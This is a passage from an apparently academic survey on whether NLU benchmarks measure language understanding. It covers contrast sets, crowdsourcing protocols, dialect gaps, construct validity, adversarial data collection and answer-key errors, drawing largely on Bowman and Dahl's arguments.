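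In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. A leading grammatical parser scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark, but it analysed every sentence correctly in only 17.3% of sets of sentences like these. Its analyses mostly seemed to depend on the words before "with", regardless of what came after.

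Across ten datasets, one of which also involved images, models scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited items than on the original test. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, RoBERTa fell from 86.1% to 71.1% and answered every question in a set correctly 59% of the time. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using items that colleagues had edited, and scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower. Their largest drop was on Quoref, a reading test about who or what a phrase refers to, where the model dropped 15.1 points. Harder items probably caused some, but not most, of the model's drop on Quoref.

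For most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 items would take an expert 17 to 50 hours. Bowman and Dahl saw this combination of broad crowdsourced data and expert correction as promising. The main limit of contrast sets is that they can only show that a system lacks a skill, not prove that it has one, because nobody can write every relevant edit.

### Changing how people write the items

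A more ambitious approach is to prevent the artifacts. For *OCNLI*, Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) hired 145 language students to write a Chinese NLI dataset of about 56,000 pairs. In one part, writers produced one hypothesis per label, as in MNLI. In the others, they produced three per label, because the researchers expected the easy ideas to run out. In one of these parts, writers could also earn a bonus for varied sentences and for contradictions without words such as "not". In another, they could use such a word in only one of every three contradictions, and the researchers cut the pay of those who broke the rule.

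The data became harder. A RoBERTa model trained on a separate, translated dataset scored 78.9% on the standard part, 71.3% on the part with bonuses and 70.8% on the part with the limit. But the artifacts remained. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa still reached 65% on the final test set, which came entirely from the bonus and limit parts, compared with 62% on MNLI. Where the rules limited negation, writers used "only" instead, and it became a new sign of contradiction. Bowman and Dahl cite OCNLI as evidence that small interventions can significantly improve data quality. The results support that claim for difficulty but give it little support for artifacts.

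Fixed rules leave writers free to settle into new habits, so Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) updated theirs every week. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* compares three groups of crowdworkers over five weekly rounds of writing NLI examples. The first group worked as usual. Each week, linguists examined the second group's sentences, trained models on them and banned five to seven more words that gave away a label. They also paid this group small bonuses for challenges such as writing a hypothesis that shares no words with the premise. The third group had the same rules and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

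Models scored about five points lower on the data from the two groups with linguists, and some shortcuts became less useful. The chatroom had no measurable effect. Models trained on the new data did no better on HANS-style traps or on other datasets, which is a drawback for training data but matters less for a test set, since a test set is meant to measure skill. The drop in agreement between annotators is a more relevant concern. It fell from 0.71 to about 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so some of the added difficulty may come from debatable items.

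Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) could better separate these two kinds of difficulty in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to four ways of writing multiple-choice reading questions. One group had no special help, and another had to explain each question it wrote. The other two took a tutorial and did three practice rounds with feedback, after which only the better writers continued. Experts judged the practice work in one of these groups, and mostly fellow crowdworkers judged it in the other. The study collected about 1,500 questions per method, and ten people then answered roughly 500 from each.

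The table gives the gap in percentage points between people and two models, RoBERTa and the stronger UnifiedQA. "Unanimous" means all annotators agreed on the answer.

| Method | Cost per question | Share unanimous | RoBERTa gap, all / unanimous | UnifiedQA gap, all / unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special help | $1.75 | 71% | 8.7 / 7.0 | 3.3 / 2.9 |
| Written explanations | $2.00 | 65% | 8.9 / 5.5 | 4.7 / 2.9 |
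| Training, judged by crowdworkers | $5.00 | 59% | 11.3 / 9.7 | 4.3 / 1.4 |
| Training, judged by experts | $3.76 | 58% | 12.2 / 13.9 | 3.0 / 6.7 |

On questions with a clear answer, training by experts about doubled the gap for both models. It also left the fewest clues: a model that saw the passage and answer choices but not the question did worst on this group's data. This is the best evidence among these experiments that better collection can produce items that are hard for the right reason. But the share of unanimous questions fell from 71% to 58%, and on all the questions together UnifiedQA's gap did not grow. A benchmark maker who used this method would have to pay for careful checking as well as training. (Counting the experts' own time brings the cost to $4.23 per question.)

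### Other varieties of English

None of these repairs adds a variety of English that the source texts lack. Dunlap and McCoy (2026) observe in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* that most tests of language understanding use standardised dialects. Scores on such tests support claims only about those dialects.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on existing questions rewritten in several dialects. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and smaller open ones, were less accurate on average. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in standard American English, accuracy in Singaporean and African American English was 5 to 16 points lower on BoolQ and 7 to 20 points lower on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

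These ranges probably exaggerate the effect of dialect. If a model guessed correctly the first time, almost any rewording could make it guess differently, and the comparison counts only changes from right to wrong. Testing a reworded version in standard English would show how much of the drop comes from rewording alone. Rewriting a question can also remove information needed to answer it, a risk that *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) examined separately for African American English. Measuring the fall in average accuracy over all questions avoids the guessing problem, but not the risk of lost information.

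Rewritten questions may also differ from how speakers of a dialect talk. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman and Demeester (2026) criticise most earlier evaluations for using artificial or stylised text, or text without its context. They instead used 100 six-turn segments from recorded conversations. The best of their three model set-ups, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, identified the dialect's features with an F1 of 0.91. But recognising a feature is a narrower skill than understanding what a speaker means. To test understanding, someone who knows the dialect well would still have to write comprehension questions about the conversations.

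## What evidence shows that a score measures understanding?

A hypothesis-only classifier can show that a system might score well without understanding. But a benchmark that passes every test of this kind could still measure something other than understanding, and Bowman and Dahl knew of no simple test that would determine whether it does.

Nobody can measure language understanding directly, and psychologists have the same difficulty with attributes such as reasoning ability. They call such an attribute a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955, and psychologists now use several kinds of evidence to support the validity of each test.

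### Four kinds of evidence, applied to one benchmark

The table shows how a researcher could look for four kinds of evidence about Cosmos, the multiple-choice reading test that uses English personal stories.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | A possible check on Cosmos | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The items cover every important part of the ability | List what readers of such stories have to do, such as follow the order of events and infer motives, and count the questions that need each skill | Hardly any question depends on the order of events |
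| Convergent | Scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability | Rank many systems on Cosmos and on a separate story test with written answers | The two rankings have little in common |
| Discriminant | Scores agree less with scores on tests of other abilities | Rank the same systems on a trivia quiz | The Cosmos ranking matches the quiz as closely as it matches the other story test |
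| Predictive | Scores forecast performance outside the test | Have the systems answer a charity's questions about letters from people seeking help, and have staff mark the answers | Systems with higher Cosmos scores make just as many mistakes |

None of these checks is enough by itself. The first is only as good as the list of skills. In the second, two tests can agree because they share a fault, so the other story test should have a different format. Predictive evidence comes closest to what users want to know, but it is expensive, and success with a charity's letters may not predict success with a hospital's.

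Bowman and Dahl require that gains on a benchmark carry over to other valid tests of the same task, which is a form of convergent validity. This requirement is hard to apply because it depends on having a second valid test.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that benchmark makers should start by writing down how the ability they want to measure relates to simpler tasks and to other abilities. Cronbach and Meehl called such a set of relations a *nomological network*. For reading comprehension, it might include a close link with vocabulary and a looser one with arithmetic. Without a nomological network, nobody can say which correlations would be worrying. If the scores contradict the network, either the benchmark or the network could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because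 benchmark design is less mature than psychological testing. Networks of human abilities may also not fit language models, though using them keeps words like "reasoning" close to their everyday meaning.

### How often benchmark makers offer evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for large language models. The papers came from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts answered a fixed set of questions about them:

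- 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure.
- The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, because people define the ability in many ways or have no clear definition of it.
- 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The first two figures together mean that only about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition. The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with other benchmarks for similar abilities, which is the starting point for convergent evidence. 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

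These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. Reviewers assessed 46 of the papers twice, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from random answers. On a yes/no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer for about 76% of papers. It is therefore uncertain whether more than half of the papers offered evidence of validity. This much disagreement is much less likely to change the finding that only a minority used statistics. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

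### Comparing many models across many benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for convergent and discriminant evidence by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Few if any benchmarks have proven validity, so the researchers had no trusted standard to compare others with. Instead, they grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, and compared the groups. If these are distinct abilities and the benchmarks are valid, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

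The researchers excluded eight benchmarks before the main comparison. One was BoolQ, SuperGLUE's yes/no reading test, on which the best model scored barely higher than the median model. Such saturation makes validity harder to check because it leaves hardly any ranking to compare. Another was bAbI, which has questions such as how to get from the office to the garden. The researchers had told the models to answer in a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north". On those 52 questions, 47 of the models scored zero, which reflected how they followed the instruction rather than how well they read.

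Among the remaining tests of ability, rankings often agreed as closely between groups as within them. Desai and colleagues then checked whether they could better predict a model's right and wrong answers on two benchmarks by giving it a separate ability score for each instead of one score for both. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction, separate scores improved prediction by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. So reasoning benchmarks differed from knowledge benchmarks no more than they differed from one another.

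Summarisation was the only ability whose results differed from the rest. The scoring method could explain this difference as well as the ability could, because only the two summarisation benchmarks in the study were scored by counting pairs of neighbouring words that also appear in a reference summary.

The evidence for reading comprehension is limited. After BoolQ was removed, the comprehension group contained only NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, and RAFT, which has models sort texts into categories. The researchers also found that scores agreed more closely between benchmarks with the same answer format than between benchmarks for the same ability. That comparison covered reasoning, comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests. A language model graded the answers on nearly all the refusal benchmarks and on none of the others, so the researchers could hardly separate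 the effect of format from that of what the benchmarks measured.

These results also do not prove that comprehension and reasoning are the same thing in language models. If a school tested children aged 5 to 15 in reading and running, the two rankings would agree closely because older children do better at both. The 53 models varied even more, and the open ones ranged from half a billion to 685 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability may drive performance on many benchmarks, and that they did not remove its effect.

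### Separating abilities from model size

Two earlier studies had trouble separating language comprehension from knowledge. Burnell and colleagues (2023) identified three abilities behind the scores of 29 models and named one "comprehension", but it also covered tests of factual knowledge and had a correlation of 0.70 with model size (on a logarithmic scale). Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to fit the scores of 591 models to a theory of human abilities that separates reading and writing from specialised knowledge, but they had to combine the two in one factor, alongside a general factor.

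Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that such general factors were mostly model size in disguise. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems that include spotting sarcasm, counting objects and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. Allowing for size reduced this to 0.48, so size explained part of the agreement but not all of it. The analysis then had three steps:

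1. *Convert the scores.* If *b* is a model's accuracy and *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing, the converted score is essentially *y* = log((*b* − *c*)/(1 − *b*)). This takes account of guessing and gives more weight to gains near the top. On a yes/no task, a rise from 90% to 95% counts twice as much as a rise from 70% to 75%.
2. *Look for hidden abilities.* The model treats each score as a weighted sum of five abilities plus an error: *y* = λ₁*f*₁ + … + λ₅*f*₅ + *e*. The weights λ belong to the task and the abilities *f* belong to the language model. A program finds the values that best reproduce all the scores. Kearns chose five abilities by comparing the real data with random data.
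3. *Let size influence the abilities.* Each ability becomes *f* = *w* log *n* + *u*, where *n* is the number of parameters, *w* is the strength of the effect of size, and *u* is whatever size does not explain.

The standard method, which uses only the second step, produced one general ability that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Using all three steps produced three abilities, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first mattered most for tasks such as counting objects and reading tables, the second for sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes, and the third for tracking objects through many steps. Kearns concluded that the single general ability had been a proxy for model size.

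Kearns's own figures cast doubt on that conclusion. With the converted scores but no information about size, the three abilities accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split. So the conversion, rather than the allowance for size, broke up the general ability. Adding size did improve the standard measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity.

Kearns also checked whether the abilities could predict scores on a new task. For each task in turn, Kearns estimated the abilities from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to the task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method that doesn't account for errors specific to one task, and 3.56 for model size alone. The advantage over the earlier method could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.637), and about 70%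 of it came from one task, Temporal sequences.

Kearns calls the results valid estimates of capabilities as far as these tasks allow, which is a large qualification because all the questions are multiple-choice and come from one collection. Kearns also interpreted the abilities after seeing which tasks went together. To show that one of these abilities is a form of language understanding, a researcher would have to say beforehand which outside test results it should predict, then run those tests. Kearns recommends a step in that direction, a follow-up study that starts from a theory of the abilities.

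### Can a finite test represent language understanding?

Some critics think that no amount of such evidence could justify a benchmark of general language understanding. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare GLUE and ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, to the museum in the children's book that inspired their title. The museum claims to hold everything in the world, but its door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that every dataset is finite and comes from a particular place and time, so none can represent a general ability, and that adding more datasets does not solve this problem.

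Raji and colleagues also fault GLUE and SuperGLUE because their makers picked tasks from available datasets instead of starting from a theory of what understanding requires. They note that the resulting tasks do not map the skills of understanding systematically and, in particular, neglect how context shapes what a speaker means. The tasks also mix knowledge of English, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which is unlimited, so no list of items could cover it. Text-only tasks also cannot fully test whether a system can work out what the other person in a conversation is thinking.

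Researchers usually don't explain why a better score on a dataset counts as progress. In *Targeting the Benchmark*, Schlangen (2020) asks them to justify two links, one from the dataset to the task and one from the task to an ability.

A dataset is a valid test of a task only if its answers are correct and its items represent the task well. Accurate captions for photographs of giraffes, for example, represent the task of describing giraffes well, but not the task of describing images in general. The dataset also fails as a test if a system can do well without information that the task should require, as hypothesis-only classifiers do.

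Using a task to measure understanding assumes that doing the task well requires certain abilities, and that competent speakers use those abilities whenever they use language. If both assumptions hold, a system that acquires the abilities through the task is a step towards a model of competent language use. Schlangen points out that a task can require an ability in people but not in machines, because a machine can rely instead on statistical patterns that people may be unable to pick up. A reading test that works well in schools may therefore be invalid for language models.

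The argument is also weak if it names the ability too vaguely. For example, the claim that answering Cosmos questions takes reading comprehension can hardly be false. A more specific claim is that it takes working out the order of events when the story tells them out of order. A researcher could test this by changing the order of events in some stories and checking whether systems change their answers. Schlangen also recommends collecting a second dataset for the same task in a different way. A system trained on the first should do well on the second without retraining, since retraining would let it learn the quirks of the new data.

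### Bowman and Dahl's reply

Bowman and Dahl can reply that they limit every claim to one task, language variety and topic domain, so they never proposed to measure language understanding in general.

A finite dataset can represent a much larger domain, just as a poll of a thousand voters can represent a whole country, as long as researchers know what the domain contains and can sample it fairly. Nobody could list all uses of language, but a researcher could come close to listing the personal stories on a given set of websites. Raji and colleagues similarly recommend benchmarks for "concrete, well-scoped and contextualized tasks".

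The reply does not work for GLUE's overall score, which combines several tasks and domains and so cannot support a restricted claim. Raji and colleagues are right that people draw broader conclusions from such averages. For example, Microsoft called DeBERTa's SuperGLUE record "an important milestone toward general AI" when announcing it.

Schlangen's demand is harder to meet. Bowman and Dahl want a benchmark to test every language skill that its task needs, which requires an account of those skills, but they doubt that suitable lists exist for most tasks. They could say that a benchmark can rank systems without such a list. If the Cosmos questions are a fair sample and the recorded answers are right, the system with the better score is better at answering questions of that kind, however it does so. But this ranking would only compare the systems' performance, not their understanding. A system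 that relies on shortcuts may lose its lead as soon as the stories or the style of question change.

Bean and colleagues make a similar distinction for GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning, partly because a model can also fail by misreading the problem.

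The restriction also makes results less useful. An insurer who wants a system to read accident reports learns little from a claim about personal stories. To rely on a Cosmos score, the insurer would need predictive evidence that systems that score higher on Cosmos also make fewer mistakes on accident reports.

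## Is it better to test on examples chosen because models fail them?

A validity check can reveal that a test is too easy to be informative, but it doesn't supply harder items. *Adversarial filtering* makes a test harder by keeping only the items that one or more reference models get wrong. Current systems will then almost certainly score badly, at least for a while. Researchers disagree about whether such a test can still show which of two systems is better.

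### How people and models build these tests

A program can filter items that already exist, or people can write new ones while a model answers them live. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, took the second route. They collected NLI items in three rounds, and each round had four steps:

1. A crowdworker gets a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
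2. The reference model labels the pair immediately. If it gives the target label, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. If it gives a different label, the writer explains why the model might have failed.
3. Two other people check each pair that fooled the model, and a third breaks any tie. The researchers discard the pair if the checkers don't support a label.
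4. The researchers build the test set entirely from confirmed model errors. They train a stronger model on the rest of the data, including attempts that fooled nobody, and start the next round against it.

In one item, the passage contrasts melee weapons, which people use in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. The writer had to contradict the passage and wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model answered "entailment". One checker chose "contradiction", another chose "neutral", and the third chose "contradiction".

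The reference model was BERT in round 1 and a group of RoBERTa models in rounds 2 and 3. Writers found it harder to fool the later models. In round 1, 18% of the hypotheses led to confirmed model errors, compared with 7% of those written for Wikipedia passages in round 3. The three test sets have 3,200 items in total.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned this procedure into a public website, open to volunteers as well as paid workers, for four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Confirmed errors made up between 33% and 44% of the examples collected for each task. (*Dynatask* (2022) later added a framework for creating new tasks on the site.)

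### The case for a moving target

Advocates of this approach point to three faults of fixed test sets, the first of which is saturation. When systems catch up with an adversarial benchmark, its makers can collect another round of examples against the new best model. Each example costs more, about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI compared with $0.64 for MNLI, but Kiela and colleagues argue that the extra cost could be worthwhile if the benchmark lasts longer.

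The second fault is artifacts. If a model has learned that "nobody" signals a contradiction, a writer can't fool it by putting "nobody" in a contradiction, so the usual formulas stop working. Adversarial NLI gives this argument partial support. A RoBERTa model trained on only the hypotheses from SNLI and MNLI scored 62% on MNLI but 29% to 33% on the three adversarial test sets, where guessing would give 33%, so the old clues no longer helped. But when the researchers added the adversarial training data, the hypothesis-only model reached 46% in round 2 and 43% in round 3, while a model that also saw the passages scored only 49% and 44%. The new data evidently had its own clues, which let a model score nearly as well without the passages as with them.

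The third fault is overfitting. Researchers who test many ideas on the same items tend to keep the ideas that happen to suit those items, whereas a new round gives them new items to test on.

Kiela and colleagues also argue, more basically, that the worst case matters more than the average case when people rely on a system in critical settings. In *Towards more meaningful benchmarks for natural language understanding*, Potts (2021) illustrated how far apart the two can be with a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to passages from SQuAD. One passage said that John Elway had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. After they added a sentence about a quarterback, Leland Stanford, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a model answered that Stanford was the 38-year-old. The system that had ranked first of 16 on the original questions dropped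 to fifth, its score falling from 81.1 to 39.4, while the seventh-place system moved up to first.

### Different errors instead of fewer

Bowman and Dahl accept most of these complaints about fixed test sets but argue that collecting model failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. It isn't necessary because careful collection can also produce hard items, and a large enough test can measure small differences even on easier ones. It isn't sufficient because a model can fail an item for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a wrong label or a bizarre question.

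They also point out that skills the reference model has mastered disappear from the test. Suppose a pool of 1,000 items includes 300 that depend on word order, and the reference model gets 297 of those right and misses 197 of the others. The filtered test has 200 items, of which three depend on word order. A new system that couldn't handle word order at all would fail 30% of the original pool, but this weakness would lower its score on the filtered test by only 1.5 points.

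Their most distinctive objection is that a system can climb the ranking by making different errors from the reference model instead of fewer. In the table below, the reference model again misses 200 of 1,000 items, and those 200 become the test. Systems A and B are equally good, but A makes most of its mistakes on the same items as the reference model, perhaps because its developers used similar training data. The mistakes of B and C are unrelated to the reference model's.

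| System | Errors in the full pool of 1,000 | Errors among the 200 filtered items | True accuracy | Score on the filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 200 | 200 | 80% | 0% |
| A | 150 | 120 | 85% | 40% |
| B | 150 | 30 | 85% | 85% |
| C | 250 | 50 | 75% | 75% |

A and B deserve the same score, but B finishes 45 points ahead. C is worse than the reference model and makes 100 more errors than A, yet it beats A by 35 points. If *r* is the share of the pool that the reference model misses, and *s* is the share that both it and the new system miss, the new system's score is

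1 − *s*/*r*.

The system's other errors don't appear in this formula. For A, *s*/*r* is 0.12/0.20, which gives a score of 40%. A developer can raise the score by lowering *s*, whatever happens to accuracy on the other 800 items. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could do this deliberately by training a new model only on text the reference model never saw, so that the two are less likely to share odd mistakes.

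Something similar happened in Adversarial NLI. The next table compares BERT and RoBERTa after training on the same two ordinary datasets, SNLI and MNLI.

| Test set | Reference model | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | none | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

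RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on MNLI but lower on rounds 2 and 3, the two rounds in which writers tried to fool RoBERTa. (The reference models in those rounds had extra training data, so they were similar to this RoBERTa but not identical.) When Nie and colleagues added all the adversarial data to both models' training, RoBERTa scored higher again, but by less than a point on those rounds, compared with about five points on MNLI. They concluded that the models had different weaknesses.

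The arithmetic also weakens the argument about worst cases, because an adversarial test set contains only the reference model's worst cases. It leaves out any example that a new system would get wrong but the reference model got right.

Kiela and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They recommend using several models with different designs as references, and they started a fourth NLI round with two such models. That should help, since a test built on errors that many models share depends less on any one model's quirks. But a system that resembles the whole group would still be at a disadvantage. They also concede that nobody can account for future models, and call this "a very valid criticism".

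### What the experiments found

Phang, Chen and two colleagues, including Bowman, tested the objection directly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They filtered the evaluation sets of MNLI, SNLI, Cosmos and SocialIQA (a test of common sense about social situations) with AFLite, an automatic method. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a reference model's internal representations of the items, removes the items that the classifiers usually get right, and repeats the process on the rest. They did this with each of 18 reference models and scored all 18 on each resulting test.

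Filtering with a stronger reference model made the test harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none exceeded 45% on the version filtered with the strongest model. The choice of reference model also changed the rankings, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Nearly every model fell several places when it was the reference, and none rose.

Part of the instability in the rankings is noise. When all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places. But noise can't explain why models consistently did worse on tests filtered using those same models. This is the result that bears on fairness, and it supports Bowman and Dahl.

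Another problem with the filtered tests was that they kept the MNLI and SNLI items whose five labellers agreed least. Filtering would also raise the share of items with wrong labels. As a rough example, suppose 20 of 1,000 items are mislabelled and the reference model finds the true answer 90% of the time. It will be marked wrong on about 18 of the mislabelled items and 98 of the others, so wrong labels will make up about 16% of the filtered test, compared with 2% of the original pool.

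People can prevent much of this by checking each item, as they did for Adversarial NLI. An expert who reviewed 500 development items from each round considered only 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable. Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about tests that people write against a live model, because so few such datasets existed. On Adversarial NLI and a similar set of reading questions, they again found signs that the reference model was disadvantaged most, but stronger models still tended to do better than weaker ones.

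A larger study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), looked at what people write when they try to fool a model. Crowdworkers were randomly assigned to three groups, and all wrote five questions about each short Wikipedia passage for the same basic pay. Two groups could also earn 15 cents for every question that fooled a model, BERT in one group and ELECTRA in the other. The third group wrote questions without a model.

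Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests than models trained on the ordinary questions. For example, on an earlier test aimed at RoBERTa, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 21.9% of the questions after adversarial training, compared with 12.8% after ordinary training. But on 12 other question-answering datasets, training on the ordinary questions usually gave better results. For BERT, the results were significantly better on nine of the 12.

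This is evidence about training data, and a poor training set could still be a good test set. The make-up of the questions is more relevant to testing. Among 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with only 50 in an equally large set of questions that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers had little reason to ask about them. In a random sample of everything the same group wrote, whether or not it fooled BERT, the number was 103. The drop from 148 to 103 therefore came from the writers trying to fool BERT, and the drop from 103 to 50 came from keeping only the questions that succeeded. Bowman and Dahl predicted this effect, and the finding is more persuasive because Kiela, who led the work on Dynabench, co-wrote the paper.

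The best evidence for the other side comes from Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They suspected that earlier studies had stopped too soon. If a model improves after every round, writers have to keep looking for new weaknesses, and over many rounds they might cover most of a task. To test this, they ran 20 rounds of NLI writing, with 550 hypotheses a round, and kept the experiment manageable by using only ten passages. One group of writers had no model to fool, another tried to fool the same model throughout, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round.

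The researchers tested the resulting models on nearly 1,000 items that experts had written about the same passages without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary data produced the most accurate models. By round 20, data from the group with the improving model was ahead. A model trained on it scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary data, which implies that the second model scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but the researchers calculated that adversarial examples were still better value.

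The adversarial hypotheses were also longer and more varied, which counts against Bowman and Dahl's prediction that this kind of collection reduces diversity. The evidence that they contain fewer artifacts is weaker. A hypothesis-only model scored 69.7% on the data from the improving model and 75.4% on the ordinary data, but always giving the more common answer would have scored about 54.6% and 58.5%, so more evenly balanced labels could explain much of the difference.

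These results don't settle the dispute about testing, for two reasons. First, Wallace and colleagues kept every hypothesis that passed the label check, including those that had failed to fool the model, whereas the Adversarial NLI test sets contain only examples the model got wrong. Second, the advantage did not extend beyond the ten passages. On HANS and MNLI, models trained on the three kinds of data did about equally well. The study is good evidence that long-running adversarial collection can produce varied training data on a narrow domain, but it doesn't resolve the different-errors problem.

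### What a low score means

Even if an adversarial test ranked systems fairly, its scores would be easy to misread. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argues that such scores are meaningless as absolute measures of ability. Anyone can collect some of a system's mistakes and make a test on which it scores zero. A careful human reader will sometimes disagree with the majority about a debatable sentence, and would also score zero on a test made only of those sentences.

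Researchers have mistakenly cited scores on examples chosen because models fail them as evidence of general weakness. In 2020, for example, Talmor and colleagues used Adversarial NLI results to support a claim that language models ignore negation. A related mistake is to cite old failures as if they applied to new systems. Papers were still citing Jia and Liang's experiment with distracting sentences as a limit of current models, although newer models did much better. On one version of that test, the best of the 16 original systems had an F1 of 47, while a model from 2019 scored 69.

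Bowman thinks that understating what systems can do is dangerous as well as inaccurate. A company that sees a system working well every day has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their warnings about its biases. Researchers who underrate current systems will also be less prepared for the effects of stronger ones. He therefore proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. (The last question also applies to suites in use in 2026 whose makers select items that leading models fail.)

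This argument concerns only absolute scores. Bowman treats whether adversarial tests can *compare* systems as a largely separate question, and the evidence from Phang and colleagues is about that question.

### Adversarial competitions

Bowman and Dahl don't reject adversarial methods altogether. In the talk on their paper, Bowman called them a promising way to spot problems in a model's behaviour. The paper suggests testing frequently on a conventional benchmark and occasionally holding an adversarial competition. People would try to fool each system, and the organisers would compare how hard it was to find valid items that did so. Every system would face items aimed at its own weaknesses, so nobody would gain by merely making different errors from a rival.

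The two sides' positions are close. Kiela and colleagues also propose measuring a system by how often people manage to fool it, and they recommend testing on the latest round, every earlier round, and good fixed test sets. If researchers follow that advice, the main remaining dispute is whether a test set built from one model's failures should ever be the main way to rank other models. The results from Phang and colleagues, and the reversal between BERT and RoBERTa, suggest that it should not.

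A competition would need stricter rules than Adversarial NLI had. Between rounds, its makers raised the pay, doubled the number of attempts and used new passages, so the drop in confirmed errors from 18% to 7% is only a loose measure of how much the models improved. Organisers could make the comparison fairer by giving every system the same passages and assigning writers at random, as Kaushik and colleagues did. Their study used two models and one group of writers who had no model to fool. It took seven months and cost about $50,000.

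## How many answer keys are wrong, and how much does it matter?

Choosing items because models fail them also raises the share of wrong labels, so the number of wrong labels a benchmark starts with matters. Bowman and Dahl trace bad labels to three causes: careless mistakes by annotators, guidelines or questions too unclear to settle the answer, and legitimate disagreement among careful readers. Better checking can deal with the first two causes, but not with legitimate disagreement.

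*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each fixable kind from school maths problems. In one problem, someone has 14 bags of cookies with 28 cookies in total, and the question is how many bags there are. The recorded answer is 2, the number of cookies per bag, so a checker only has to change it to 14. In another, a farmer has ten stalls of cows and divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The stall numbers contradict each other, so a checker has to rewrite or remove the problem.

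### Errors in MMLU

MMLU has more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected them from free online sources and documented little about how they had checked the answers. A full check would need specialists in every subject, and Stanford AI Lab considers checking benchmarks this way too expensive.

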